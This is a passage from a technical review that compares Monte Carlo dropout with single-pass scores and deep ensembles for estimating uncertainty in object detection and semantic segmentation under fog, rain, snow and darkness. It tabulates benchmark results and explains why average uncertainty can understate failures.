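The test should compare the same scenes in clear and bad conditions. If the clear images come from one city and the foggy ones from another, any difference in the uncertainty score may be due to the city rather than the fog. This is a serious risk because the camera and the Swiss roads seemed to matter so much in the ACDC results. The number of passes, the dropout settings and the confidence cut-off should also stay the same in every condition.

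The test should include a record of the weather in the training data, covering both pre-training and fine-tuning, because fog is a distribution shift only for a network that has seen little of it. For example, Müller and colleagues tested detectors trained on COCO, whose classes include skis and snowboards, so snow was hardly new to those detectors.

The entropy of an ordinary softmax output is a baseline that needs only a single pass. If it rises as much in fog as the dropout score and ranks mistakes just as well, the repeated passes have added nothing. Müller and colleagues did not include this baseline, so their results do not show whether any of their three techniques does better than a single pass.

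A **deep ensemble**, made of several copies of the network each trained from a different random start, gives a second estimate of disagreement. Running five copies takes about as much computation as five full dropout passes, so a fair comparison uses equal numbers of passes. The ensemble also takes five times as much training. Postels and colleagues include both baselines and average their results over five independent training runs, which reduces the influence of a lucky random start.

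### How missed objects distort the average

A missed object has no uncertainty score, so a detector's average covers only the objects it found. Suppose a detector finds all 100 objects on a clear day. The 60 easy ones have an uncertainty of 0.2 each and the 40 hard ones have 0.7, which gives a mean of 0.40. In fog it misses all 40 hard objects, and the uncertainty of the other 60 rises to 0.3. The mean falls by a quarter to 0.30, even though uncertainty rose for every object still detected. If the uncertainty of those 60 had doubled to 0.4, the mean would have stayed the same.

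This selection effect can make both ECE and AUARC look better than they should. The size of the effect depends on the confidence cut-off, and Müller and colleagues call for tests that don't need a cut-off. Their own Brier score has a related gap because it includes only correct detections and so ignores confident false alarms.

With matched scenes, a tester can compare only the objects found in both conditions. In the example, this gives the true rise from 0.2 to 0.3, but only for the easy objects. The tester also has to report recall, because the fall from 100 to 60 objects is the more serious result. Another option is the probability-based detection quality described earlier, which penalises missed objects. Both *GroupEnsemble* and Franchi and colleagues report it.

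Segmentation mostly avoids the problem because every pixel has a score. However, annotators often leave unreadable areas unlabelled, and the accuracy figures then exclude those pixels. ACDC recovers many of them in a second round of labelling, which uses the clear view of the scene, but pixels that are still unclear remain excluded.

### Checklist for a published claim

- Does the claim concern a rise in average uncertainty, the ranking of mistakes or the match between confidence and accuracy, and does the measure fit it?
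- Does accuracy fall in the conditions where uncertainty is supposed to rise?
- Does the AUROC separate wrong predictions from right ones, and does it do so within each condition?
- Do the clear and bad images show the same places through the same camera?
- What weather did the network see in training and pre-training?
- Does the method beat the entropy of a single pass, and how close does it come to a deep ensemble?
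- For a detector, what are the recall and the confidence cut-off in each condition?
- If the weather is synthetic, does the result also hold on real images?

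## Test results for object detectors

Müller and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout on photographs of real bad weather by running their three fine-tuned detectors on the weather images in COCO-O. All three detectors became less accurate, and the mean predictive entropy of their detections rose by very different amounts.

| Detector | mAP, ordinary photographs | mAP, bad weather | Entropy, ordinary photographs | Entropy, bad weather | Rise in entropy |
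|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.168 | 0.796 | 1.101 | 38% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.413 | 0.00920 | 0.01005 | 9% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.393 | 0.0936 | 0.0942 | 0.6% |

COCO-O also contains paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. Müller and colleagues conclude from the whole collection that entropy rises consistently but only slightly as accuracy falls. The weather figures fit that pattern, but the sizes of the three rises are easy to misread.

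### Why the percentages are not comparable

Faster R-CNN's percentage response to bad weather was about 60 times that of RT-DETRx, but the two figures may not be directly comparable because Faster R-CNN's entropy uses a different formula from the averages over 80 classes reported for the other two detectors.

Even YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, which use the same formula, are hard to compare in percentages. Multiplying their averages by 80 gives the total entropy per detection, which rises from 0.74 to 0.80 bits for YOLOv8x and from 7.49 to 7.54 bits for RT-DETRx. The increases are similar, at about 0.07 and 0.05 bits, but RT-DETRx's looks negligible as a percentage because its starting level is ten times as high. The winning class can contribute at most 1 bit to that level, so the other 79 classes contribute at least 6.5 of the 7.5 bits.

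Müller and colleagues suggest that YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx are overconfident because their entropy stays within a narrow range, and that Faster R-CNN expresses epistemic uncertainty better. The figures can't establish either point, because the entropy formulas differ and predictive entropy does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. Greater uncertainty was also more justified for Faster R-CNN, which lost 38 per cent of its mAP in bad weather, compared with 17 per cent for YOLOv8x and 12 per cent for RT-DETRx.

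### Bad weather compared with paintings

RT-DETRx was less accurate on bad-weather photographs than on paintings, but also less uncertain. Its mAP was 0.393 in bad weather and 0.414 on paintings, and its entropy was 0.0942 and 0.1000, respectively. Compared with ordinary photographs, paintings lowered mAP by 0.035 and raised entropy by 0.0064, while bad weather lowered mAP by 0.056 and raised entropy by only 0.0006. An alarm based on mean entropy would therefore respond to paintings before bad weather.

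The same reversal appeared when Müller and colleagues used DropBlock or stochastic depth in RT-DETRx, so it is probably not specific to unit dropout. One possible reason is that a painted dog still looks like an object but could belong to several classes. Fog or rain can hide a dog completely, and an object that the detector misses doesn't affect the average.

Entropy matches loss of accuracy better across all seven sets of images, including the ordinary photographs. The rank correlation between the two is 0.75 for Faster R-CNN, 0.93 for YOLOv8x and 0.82 for RT-DETRx. Entropy also rises more clearly under large shifts. On tattoos, for example, RT-DETRx lost 69 per cent of its mAP and its entropy rose by 33 per cent. Bad weather is a much milder shift, so its effect on entropy is harder to detect.

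The choice of random layer made less difference than the choice of detector. In bad weather, DropBlock raised entropy by 29 per cent in Faster R-CNN, 6 per cent in YOLOv8x and 1.3 per cent in RT-DETRx. Stochastic depth raised it by 46, 9 and 2.5 per cent respectively.

### What the weather test leaves open

The test has no single-pass baseline, so it cannot show whether dropout caused any of the rise. Müller and colleagues report only predictive entropy for the shifted images, not mutual information, which would have measured how much the passes disagreed.

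The weather split also mixes conditions that may affect a detector very differently. Mahin and colleagues found that DETR, an older transformer-based detector, lost 35 per cent of its mAP50 in rain and 24 per cent in snow, but very little in fog. If RT-DETRx behaves similarly, its uncertainty should rise in rain and stay nearly flat in fog, but the average over all the weather images can't show this difference.

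RT-DETRx's mAP on ordinary photographs is 0.449 here but 0.484 in the study's main comparison, and Müller and colleagues do not explain the difference. The gap of 0.035 is more than half the size of the loss in bad weather, so it matters which settings they used.

In the main comparison, RT-DETRx kept only boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.5, while YOLOv8x kept those above 0.15. If the weather test used the same cut-offs, RT-DETRx would have discarded many of the faint objects it should have been most uncertain about.

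### Artificial brightness, noise and blur

COCO-O has no severity levels, so it cannot show how uncertainty changes as conditions get worse. Mielke (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection*, used COCO images with five levels of artificial damage. Mielke trained nine dropout versions of YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, from scratch. Each had a drop rate of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 in the backbone, the head or the neck that connects them.

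Each version ran 20 passes. Mielke merged boxes that overlapped by at least 0.5 and kept an object only if at least half the passes found it. An extra output predicted the noise in the box coordinates, so Mielke had separate measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for the class and position of each box.

The image collection included artificial fog and snow, but Mielke analysed only one type of damage from each of four groups and chose brightness to represent weather. The results are therefore not direct evidence about fog or snow. Brightness is closer to a lighting problem, and random pixel noise only roughly approximates the effect of darkness on a camera sensor.

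The table shows how many boxes the detector drew without dropout. On undamaged images, it drew 4.88 boxes per image, with a mean diameter of 214.

| Damage | Boxes per image, level 3 | Boxes per image, level 5 | Mean box diameter, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.03 | 3.38 | 238 |
| Motion blur | 1.69 | 0.73 | 506 |
| Pixelation | 2.76 | 0.77 | 234 |
| Random noise | 1.08 | 0.08 | 406 |

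At the highest brightness level, the uncertainty measures were generally only 5 to 10 per cent above their starting values, although the detector without dropout had lost about 30 per cent of its boxes. All four measures rose steadily with head dropout at a rate of 0.5, which was the most reliable setting. With backbone dropout, uncertainty about the class rose but uncertainty about the box position did not respond properly. With neck dropout, the epistemic measures stayed nearly flat.

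Mielke's class measures may also miss one of the main effects of fog. YOLOv8 scores each class separately, but Mielke converted its raw scores with softmax, which depends only on the differences between classes. Suppose "car" has a raw score of 2 and "truck" a raw score of −3, and fog lowers both by 2. YOLOv8's probability for "car" falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Softmax over these two classes gives "car" a probability of 0.993 before and after, so the entropy doesn't change even though the car has become much harder to see.

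Motion blur raised the uncertainty measures more than brightness did, and all the dropout settings behaved largely as expected. The measures became erratic under heavy noise. At level 5, the detector without dropout drew only one box for every 12 images, which left very few boxes to average.

A deep ensemble of 20 detectors gave smoother results under noise but still showed the selection effect. The detectors' disagreement about box positions rose up to level 3 and then fell, even though the images kept getting worse. Mielke attributes the fall to the loss of small, difficult objects, which fits the increase in mean box diameter.

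In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Tai, Al Amiri and colleagues (2025) also pair Monte Carlo dropout with noise injection. They argue that computer vision in autonomous vehicles needs continuous monitoring. Mielke's noise results suggest that such a monitor should track the number of boxes as well as their mean uncertainty. A sudden fall from five boxes per image to almost none is an obvious warning on a busy street but could be harmless on an empty road.

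Mielke also used the ensemble as a reference for the dropout versions. Only head dropout at 0.3 or 0.5 reached a similar level of epistemic uncertainty, while backbone and neck dropout usually gave lower values. Mielke did not test whether the ensemble's more uncertain boxes were more often wrong, so the ensemble is only a presumed standard for uncertainty.

At the highest brightness level, the detector with head dropout at 0.5 produced 4.17 boxes per image, compared with 3.38 for the detector without dropout. Mielke takes this as a sign of more robust detection, but the count includes false detections. Without precision and recall at that level, it is unclear whether the extra boxes mark real objects.

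### From day to night

*Uncertainty Estimation for Object Detection* (Beckersjürgen, 2019) used RetinaNet on real night images and included a single-pass baseline. Beckersjürgen averaged each candidate box over 30 passes before non-maximum suppression.

Beckersjürgen fine-tuned the detector on 41,972 BDD100K images from daytime, dawn and dusk. Many of the training images were taken through a windscreen and contained blur, flare or raindrops. The test set had 3,035 images from the same times of day, and another 31,957 images were taken at night.

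Without dropout, mAP50 fell from 0.488 by day to 0.408 at night, a loss of 16 per cent. The dropout versions lost a similar amount of accuracy. Mahin and colleagues measured a far larger loss, but their night images came from a different dataset. Beckersjürgen kept dawn and dusk in the training set to make the shift moderate.

**Ranking mistakes.** Beckersjürgen removed the most uncertain detections from the daytime results in steps of 5 per cent, as if passing them to a human expert, and measured the precision and recall of the rest. The baseline removed the detections whose ordinary score was closest to 0.5, while the dropout method removed those with the highest variance between passes.

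When 5 to 10 per cent of detections were removed and referred to the expert, the ordinary score improved performance much more than dropout variance did. Each image had about 43 candidate detections, so this meant referring two to four per image. Dropout in the head gave the largest gain in precision after 20 per cent of detections had been removed, but recall fell at first. Averaging the dropout variance over all classes did not beat the baseline either.

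This result contradicted an earlier study of medical eye images, in which dropout had been better at identifying difficult cases. Beckersjürgen suggests that a detector is trained on so many background patches that its ordinary score becomes more reliable than a classifier's. That is plausible, but the thesis does not test it.

Beckersjürgen then tested whether the scores detect the change to night by comparing each score's daytime distribution with its distribution on 1,000 night images. The comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

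Raw dropout variance had a KS statistic of 0.001, which made it useless for telling day from night, while the ordinary score had 0.184. Raw variance does poorly because it depends heavily on the score itself. The score is a probability that RetinaNet computes from a raw output using the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is steepest in the middle. If dropout raises the raw output by 0.5, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.62, but a score of 0.95 becomes only 0.97. A score near 0.5 will therefore vary a lot between passes, even on a familiar image.

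Beckersjürgen corrected for this by grouping detections with similar scores:

adjusted variance = (variance − mean variance in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Suppose detections scored near 0.5 have a mean variance of 0.006 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and those scored near 0.95 have a mean variance of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0005. A detection scored at 0.5 with a variance of 0.010 and one scored at 0.95 with a variance of 0.002 both get an adjusted variance of 2, because each is two standard deviations above the mean for its score, even though the raw variances differ by a factor of five.

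With dropout at 0.2 in the head, the adjusted variance reached a KS statistic of 0.357 between day and night detections, almost twice that of the ordinary score. If day and night detections were equally common, the best threshold would correctly classify a single detection as day or night about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the ordinary score. Combining detections from the same image, which usually contains many, should be more reliable. With dropout at 0.2 in the backbone, the adjusted variance reached a KS statistic of only 0.069.

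The figure of 0.001 for the raw variance is oddly low, since two random samples of 10,000 detections from the same distribution would typically differ by about 0.012. The comparison may have included a huge number of low-scoring candidate boxes, or grouped the values too coarsely to show a difference. The advantage of the adjusted score needs confirming on another dataset before anyone relies on it.

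Beckersjürgen also expects the method to fail in extreme cases. On a completely black or white image, the detector would probably report only background, with high confidence. The ordinary scores would then differ most from those on familiar images, and adjusted dropout variance would be the weaker signal.

**Box positions.** Hildebrand, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Distribution Shift in Probabilistic Object Detection Under Adverse Weather*, also object that current detectors tend to give only point estimates. Beckersjürgen compared two remedies: Monte Carlo dropout and a detector that directly predicts the spread of each box edge using a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

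The directly predicted spread matched the real errors well on the test images, whereas the spread between dropout passes was too small. Direct prediction also needed only one pass, but its detections were slightly less accurate (a daytime mAP50 of 0.472 compared with 0.488). Beckersjürgen did not report how well either estimate matched the real errors at night.

### Where the results agree, and why they differ

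The two YOLOv8 studies found similar increases in uncertainty. Entropy rose by 9 per cent in Müller and colleagues' weather test, and Mielke's measures generally rose by 5 to 10 per cent with brightness. The studies used different detector versions, dropout positions and entropy formulas, so the small rise in mean uncertainty is probably not due to one formula. But both averages leave out missed objects, so they could understate how much harder recognition had become.

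The placement of dropout explains some of the differences. Mielke and Beckersjürgen both found that dropout responded better in the head than in the backbone. Müller and colleagues used it only in the backbone, so their weather results may understate what Monte Carlo dropout can do. Moving dropout to the head is still unlikely to produce a large rise in uncertainty, because even with Mielke's best setting, uncertainty rose only modestly with brightness.

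Riedlinger and colleagues' tests on KITTI support Beckersjürgen's poor result for ranking mistakes, since the ordinary score separated correct boxes from wrong ones better than dropout did. Miller and colleagues found a clearer benefit for unknown objects, but only about one point for familiar classes. Repeated passes seem to help more with noticing unfamiliar input than with judging familiar kinds of cars or pedestrians. The adjusted variance fits this pattern, since it helped to detect the change to night after raw variance had failed to rank daytime mistakes.

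A driver at night needs to know which current detections are wrong, but none of these three experiments measured that. Müller and colleagues ranked errors on ordinary photographs, Beckersjürgen ranked them on daytime images, and Mielke reported averages. Beckersjürgen's night images already have labelled boxes, so a direct test could compare the ordinary score, the raw variance and the adjusted variance on those images alone, using AUROC for the boxes the detector draws and recall for the objects it misses.

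## Test results for networks that label every pixel

Monte Carlo dropout is easier to apply and evaluate in pixel labelling than in detection. Averaging the passes doesn't require matching boxes. Missed pedestrians also stay in the results, because pixels wrongly labelled as road still have scores and count towards ECE and AUROC.

Errors on small objects can still have little effect on scores averaged over all pixels. A distant pedestrian covering 400 pixels takes up 0.02 per cent of a 2,048 × 1,024 image. If the network labelled all 400 as road with complete confidence, the ECE for that image would rise by only about 0.0002. mIoU is more sensitive to such errors because it gives "person" and "road" equal weight.

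### Fog, rain and snow in MUAD

Franchi and colleagues trained two segmentation networks, the convolutional network DeepLabv3+ and the small transformer SegFormer-B0, on MUAD's clear-weather images. They then tested them on images with medium and severe fog, rain and snow. The table compares a single pass, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble.

| Network | Method | mIoU, normal | mIoU, severe | ECE, normal | ECE, medium | ECE, severe |
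|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | Single pass | 68.9 | 22.5 | 0.0138 | 0.3238 | 0.4567 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Dropout | 65.3 | 27.7 | 0.0172 | 0.2587 | 0.3846 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Ensemble | 69.8 | 23.9 | 0.0129 | 0.2444 | 0.4500 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Single pass | 69.0 | 30.0 | 0.0135 | 0.1004 | 0.2396 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Dropout | 68.6 | 26.6 | 0.0119 | 0.0758 | 0.1594 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Ensemble | 70.0 | 31.7 | 0.0115 | 0.0837 | 0.3167 |

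In severe weather, dropout was the best calibrated of the three methods with both networks. Compared with a single pass, it reduced ECE by 16 per cent in DeepLabv3+ and 33 per cent in SegFormer-B0. In normal weather, however, dropout gave DeepLabv3+ its highest ECE and lowered its mIoU by 3.6 points.

Even so, the dropout networks were badly calibrated in severe weather. Their ECE of 0.38 means that confidence and accuracy differed by 38 percentage points on average. ECE does not show the direction of the gap, but overconfidence is much more likely than underconfidence when accuracy has fallen sharply on unfamiliar images. If the networks were overconfident by the same amount at every confidence level, labels given 90 per cent confidence would be right about 52 per cent of the time.

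The choice of network affected calibration more than the choice of uncertainty method. In severe weather, a single pass of SegFormer-B0 had an ECE of 0.24, well below the 0.38 of DeepLabv3+ with dropout. Replacing a poorly calibrated DeepLabv3+ might therefore improve calibration more than running it ten times with dropout.

Dropout's effect on accuracy also depended on the network. In severe weather, it raised DeepLabv3+'s mIoU by about five points but lowered SegFormer-B0's by more than three. More accurate labels may therefore explain part of the improved calibration in DeepLabv3+. SegFormer-B0's labels became less accurate, so its calibration probably improved because the network became less confident.

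Some of these comparisons are less certain than their four-decimal precision implies, because the table gives no spread across training runs and the DeepLabv3+ ensemble was slightly better calibrated than dropout at the medium level. The SegFormer-B0 ensemble's ECE of 0.3167 has the same digits as its mIoU of 31.67 per cent, which could be a copying error, but a similar ECE of 0.3305 on severe-weather images with unknown objects makes the figure plausible.

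**Unknown objects in bad weather.** Franchi and colleagues also measured how well each method separated unknown objects, such as bears and food stands, from familiar ones. Without bad weather, dropout had an AUROC of 0.844 with DeepLabv3+, below both the single pass (0.862) and the ensemble (0.871). In severe weather, dropout had the highest AUROC with both networks, at 0.686 for DeepLabv3+ and 0.697 for SegFormer-B0. The single pass scored 0.602 and 0.656, and the ensemble scored 0.610 and 0.594.

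This advantage would be hard to use in a car, because to catch 95 per cent of the unknown pixels in severe weather, the dropout versions would also have to flag about two-thirds of the familiar ones. These AUROCs measure how well the networks separate unknown objects from familiar ones, and the benchmark has no equivalent figure for wrong labels on familiar objects.

A depth network estimates the distance to the surface at each pixel. On MUAD's severe-weather images, dropout was the most accurate method, with a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 6.28, compared with 6.99 for a single pass and 7.50 for an ensemble of three networks.

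The results for uncertainty estimates were more mixed. The test discards the most uncertain pixels step by step and compares the remaining error with the error a perfect ordering would leave, so lower scores are better. Dropout did worse than the ensemble when error was measured by RMSE (1.38 against 1.18), but better when it was measured relative to the true distance (0.128 against 0.153).

Ensembles did better on accuracy in a later benchmark on the same dataset. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for uncertainty methods, compared ten dropout passes with ensembles of four networks, all using the UNet architecture. The deep ensemble labelled pixels more accurately but was less well calibrated than a single ordinary network. The benchmark does not report MUAD scores separately for each weather level, so it does not test dropout's advantage in severe weather.

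### Rain and fading light in CARLA

Postels and colleagues measured whether pixels that a network labelled wrongly were more uncertain than those it labelled correctly, a comparison missing from MUAD's results. They trained a convolutional segmentation network with a dropout rate of 0.4 on midday scenes from the CARLA simulator, then lowered the sun and increased the rain in small steps. Every test drive followed the same route past the same objects, so only the light or the rain changed.

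A second test used Cityscapes-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to real street images. Only a few of these, such as fog, frost and snow, represent weather. The rest include blur, noise and compression. SNGP, MIR and DDU in the table are single-pass methods designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty. As before, the relative score is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Method | CARLA: AUROC | CARLA: relative score | Cityscapes-C: AUROC | Cityscapes-C: relative score |
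|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax entropy | 0.854 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.737 |
| Dropout | 0.843 | 0.730 | 0.846 | 0.785 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.751 |
| SNGP | 0.853 | 0.813 | 0.833 | 0.759 |
| MIR | 0.744 | 0.619 | 0.729 | 0.564 |
| DDU | 0.467 | −0.038 | 0.731 | 0.542 |

In CARLA, dropout assigned higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong pixel than to a randomly chosen right one 84 per cent of the time. Ordinary softmax entropy did slightly better with a single pass, so dropout's repeated passes brought no benefit on this measure. On Cityscapes-C, dropout did better than softmax entropy and every other method in the table.

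Postels and colleagues conclude that ensembles and dropout are better than most of the specialised single-pass methods, and this is true on both datasets. They also write that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, but on CARLA SNGP was marginally worse on both measures.

Dropout looks weaker on the relative score than on AUROC. The relative score averages accuracy over progressively larger groups of pixels, starting with the most certain, so a confident mistake lowers nearly all of the accuracies being averaged, especially those for the smallest groups. A mistake 1 per cent of the way down the certainty ranking lowers the relative score almost seven times as much as one halfway down, compared with about twice as much for AUROC. Dropout's relative score was 0.730, against 0.818 for softmax, which suggests that more of dropout's mistakes were among the pixels it ranked as most certain.

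Postels and colleagues used mutual information for dropout and entropy for softmax, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Mutual information is zero for a dark pixel that gets a probability of 0.5 on every pass, so dropout might have done better with predictive entropy. But the choice of measure can't fully explain dropout's result, since they also used mutual information for the ensemble, which had the highest AUROC.

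The CARLA figures also pool all levels of light and rain, including the clear images, which can make a ranking look better than it is within any one condition. The appendix plots each level separately and describes the specialised single-pass methods as worse calibrated across the levels, especially those that model the distribution of internal features. It gives no numerical results for dropout at the individual levels. The appendix mentions three training runs for segmentation, but the main text gives five.

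In one example from the appendix, at the darkest setting, with the sun 5° below the horizon, all the networks labelled almost the whole sky as building. Softmax was the most confident in this labelling, with high uncertainty only near the edges of objects, whereas dropout gave higher uncertainty in the wrongly labelled areas. Dropout may therefore be more useful in extreme darkness than the pooled figures suggest.

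The uncertainty maps are weak evidence for this because each was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A bright patch of sky means that uncertainty was higher there than in the rest of the same image, but not that it would have exceeded a fixed alarm threshold. One mislabelled sky also produces a huge number of wrong pixels, so the pixel count greatly overstates the number of independent failures in the test.

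Postels and colleagues found a clearer benefit in image classification. On damaged versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs, dropout's AUROC was 0.084 and 0.056 higher than that of softmax entropy. It was only 0.031 higher on Cityscapes-C, and 0.011 lower in CARLA. Good results on small classification images therefore do not reliably predict results on driving scenes at dusk.

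### Labels and distances from one network

*A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that label pixels, estimate distances or do both. It compared dropout with deep ensembles and with sub-ensembles, whose members share one encoder but have separate output heads. Dropout used ten passes at a rate of 0.2 or 0.5.

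On ordinary Cityscapes images, a dropout rate of 0.2 reduced the segmentation network's ECE from 0.033 to 0.007 and lowered mIoU by 1.3 points. At 0.5, mIoU fell from 77.2 to 66.2 and ECE was 0.028, so most of the calibration benefit disappeared. The effect on the separate depth network was worse, with RMSE rising from 7.5 to 21.6.

In the network that did both tasks, dropout at a rate of 0.2 left mIoU unchanged and lowered ECE from 0.028 to 0.020. The deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.015 and the sub-ensemble 0.009. Dropout flagged 59 per cent of the wrongly labelled pixels as uncertain, the same share as a single pass.

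Landgraf and colleagues recommend deep ensembles particularly for unfamiliar conditions, but their weather tests compared the ensemble only with the single network. The results show how much an ensemble improves on one pass, but not how it compares with dropout in fog or rain.

| Synthetic condition | mIoU: single / ensemble | ECE: single / ensemble | Wrong pixels flagged: single / ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
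| Original images | 73.8 / 75.5 | 0.028 / 0.015 | 59% / 61% |
| Fog, 600 m visibility | 70.7 / 72.7 | 0.035 / 0.028 | 60% / 63% |
| Fog, 300 m visibility | 67.4 / 69.9 | 0.054 / 0.056 | 61% / 64% |
| Fog, 150 m visibility | 60.9 / 63.9 | 0.078 / 0.045 | 59% / 64% |
| Lightest rain | 60.8 / 67.3 | 0.020 / 0.004 | 66% / 74% |
| Heaviest rain | 58.2 / 61.2 | 0.045 / 0.023 | 67% / 76% |

The ensemble labelled pixels more accurately in every row and was usually better calibrated. The rain images also contain fog. In the lightest rain, the single network's ECE was lower than on the original images, even though its mIoU was 13 points lower. This may be because the rain test used different images, since the paper describes matched images only for the fog test.

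The share of wrong pixels flagged is harder to interpret because the threshold was the mean uncertainty of each image. If fog doubled the entropy of every pixel, the threshold would also double and the same pixels would be flagged. The share therefore measures how well uncertainty ranks pixels within an image, not whether fog would trigger an alarm.

Landgraf and colleagues also tried the median uncertainty as the threshold, which marks half the pixels in an image as uncertain. On the original images, this flagged 85 per cent of the single network's wrong pixels, up from 59 per cent, with the same network and uncertainty scores. Much of the gain came from flagging more pixels, including correct ones.

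The fog here was also much less damaging than MUAD's severe weather. At 150 m visibility, the single network lost 13 points of mIoU and had an ECE of 0.078, while SegFormer-B0 lost 39 points and had an ECE of 0.24 in severe MUAD weather. The networks and training data differ, but good calibration in moderate fog does not guarantee good calibration in worse conditions.

### Large pretrained backbones

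Newer segmentation networks often start from an encoder trained on a very large image collection. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, used the encoder of SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, and trained a new decoder for street scenes. They compared dropout with sub-ensembles and two other methods on Cityscapes, on the hardest versions of Cityscapes with synthetic rain and fog, and on indoor scenes.

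On ordinary Cityscapes images, the single-pass network estimated uncertainty worse than every method except evidential learning, which predicts uncertainty in one pass. Dropout therefore estimated uncertainty better than a single pass, but the sub-ensemble had the best calibration and uncertainty estimates. Across the whole study, the researchers found trade-offs between accuracy, reliability and running time, and pretraining on more images did not produce one method that was best at everything.

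The position of the dropout layer may limit what uncertainty it can measure. In this design, the layer is in the small output head, after the SAM2 encoder, so the spread between passes leaves out any uncertainty about the encoder. The sub-ensemble's members also share the encoder, but their ten decoders are initialised separately, so their predictions can differ more.

*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tested dropout more broadly, with three backbones including DINOv2, another large pretrained model. It measured calibration and the detection of failed images and unknown objects. The shift was between real Cityscapes images and the simulated VIPER dataset, so the results do not directly concern weather. A single pass was adequate for some tasks. Sampling methods improved results by around 75 per cent in some settings but made them much worse in others. Results from one dataset or backbone did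 not reliably apply to another.

Pixel labelling normally needs no matching between passes, but Smith and Ferrie's experiments were an exception. Their network, Mask2Former, predicts a fixed number of candidate masks, each with its own class probabilities, and a given mask may correspond to different objects on different passes. They therefore matched masks by the distance between the masks' pixel values before averaging. When only class labels are needed, converting each pass's output to class scores for every pixel before averaging should make this matching unnecessary.

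### Real bad weather

All the bad-weather results for dropout above come from simulated scenes or artificially altered photographs. *Semantic Prism* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides a single-pass comparison on real images from ACDC. SegFormer-B0, trained on Cityscapes, scored 71.1 mIoU on Cityscapes and 46.5 on ACDC. Its ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.106, and its AUROC for detecting wrong pixels fell from 0.934 to 0.841. Softmax confidence still ranked many wrong pixels below correct ones, but it was much less well calibrated.

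Cai and colleagues also improved the ranking of errors without repeated passes. Their network makes a first prediction and then refines it, and their uncertainty score combines each pixel's confidence, the confidence of neighbouring pixels and the disagreement between the two stages. On ACDC, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong pixels from 0.658 to 0.756. The predicted labels were identical in both cases, so the gain came entirely from the score. In a test on real weather, dropout would need to beat both this kind of single-pass score and plain softmax.

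Their comparison does not include dropout, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of it on ACDC. Results on MUAD allow a rough estimate. SegFormer-B0's ECE on ACDC was close to the 0.100 it had in MUAD's medium weather, where dropout reduced ECE by about a quarter. The same reduction on ACDC would lower its ECE to about 0.08, still seven times its value on clear Cityscapes images.

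## Why the estimate can stay low when the network is wrong

In tests, detectors and segmentation networks made many confident mistakes in bad weather and at night. Some of these mistakes come from poor settings, and choosing a better drop rate or moving the dropout layers can fix them. Others result from the way dropout produces its spread, and tuning does not remove them.

### The spread need not shrink as the data grow

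Epistemic uncertainty ought to fall as a network sees more training images. Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that the spread between dropout passes doesn't have to. A single linear output is enough to see why. It adds up the signals from several units:

y = b + Σ w_i × a_i × z_i / (1 − p)

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, w_i is its weight and b is a constant bias. The switch z_i is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the switch by 1 − p divides that variance by (1 − p)², which leaves p / (1 − p). The units switch independently, so their variances add up:

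variance of y = p / (1 − p) × Σ (w_i × a_i)²

The number of training images affects the spread of the dropout predictions only through the weights and activations that training produces. If a second batch of 10,000 images doesn't change the weights, the spread stays the same, although a Bayesian model would have become more certain.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected an error in Osband's derivation and tested the result by fitting a linear layer with 500 weights to random numbers with a mean of 10. The predicted variance is 0.050 at a drop rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at 0.5, however scattered the numbers are. The measured variances were 0.058 and 0.214 when the data had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 and 0.249 when it was 10. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the excess to sampling noise, but they ran a million passes, which should leave very little.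 The excess could also come from weights that had not all settled at the same value, which would raise the sum of their squares. Either way, the drop rate affected the variance much more than the scatter in the data did.

The formula also makes the spread grow with the size of the prediction. If a network predicts 60 m for one car and 20 m for another by tripling every activation, the first prediction gets three times the standard deviation of the second, whether or not it is less reliable. Verdoja and Kyrki found the same scaling in a small nonlinear network. They suggest keeping dropout away from the output when the outputs vary widely, because nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer weaken the effect. That advice conflicts with the detector results, in which Mielke and Beckersjürgen both found that dropout responded better in the head than in the backbone.

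In another of their tests, the training data were noisy but had the same average, 0.5, for every input. Training drove the last layer's weights to zero and its bias to 0.5, so every pass gave the same output and the spread was zero. The spread would also be zero for any input far outside the training range.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) extended the objection to networks of any design. Duplicating every image in the dataset doesn't change the average loss that training minimises, so the best weights and the spread stay the same. A Bayesian model that counted the copies as new observations would narrow its distribution. Osband and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived. It also holds the weight decay fixed, whereas the formula from Gal and Ghahramani lowers it as the dataset grows. Lower weight decay may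 change the weights, but it doesn't change a drop rate set by hand.

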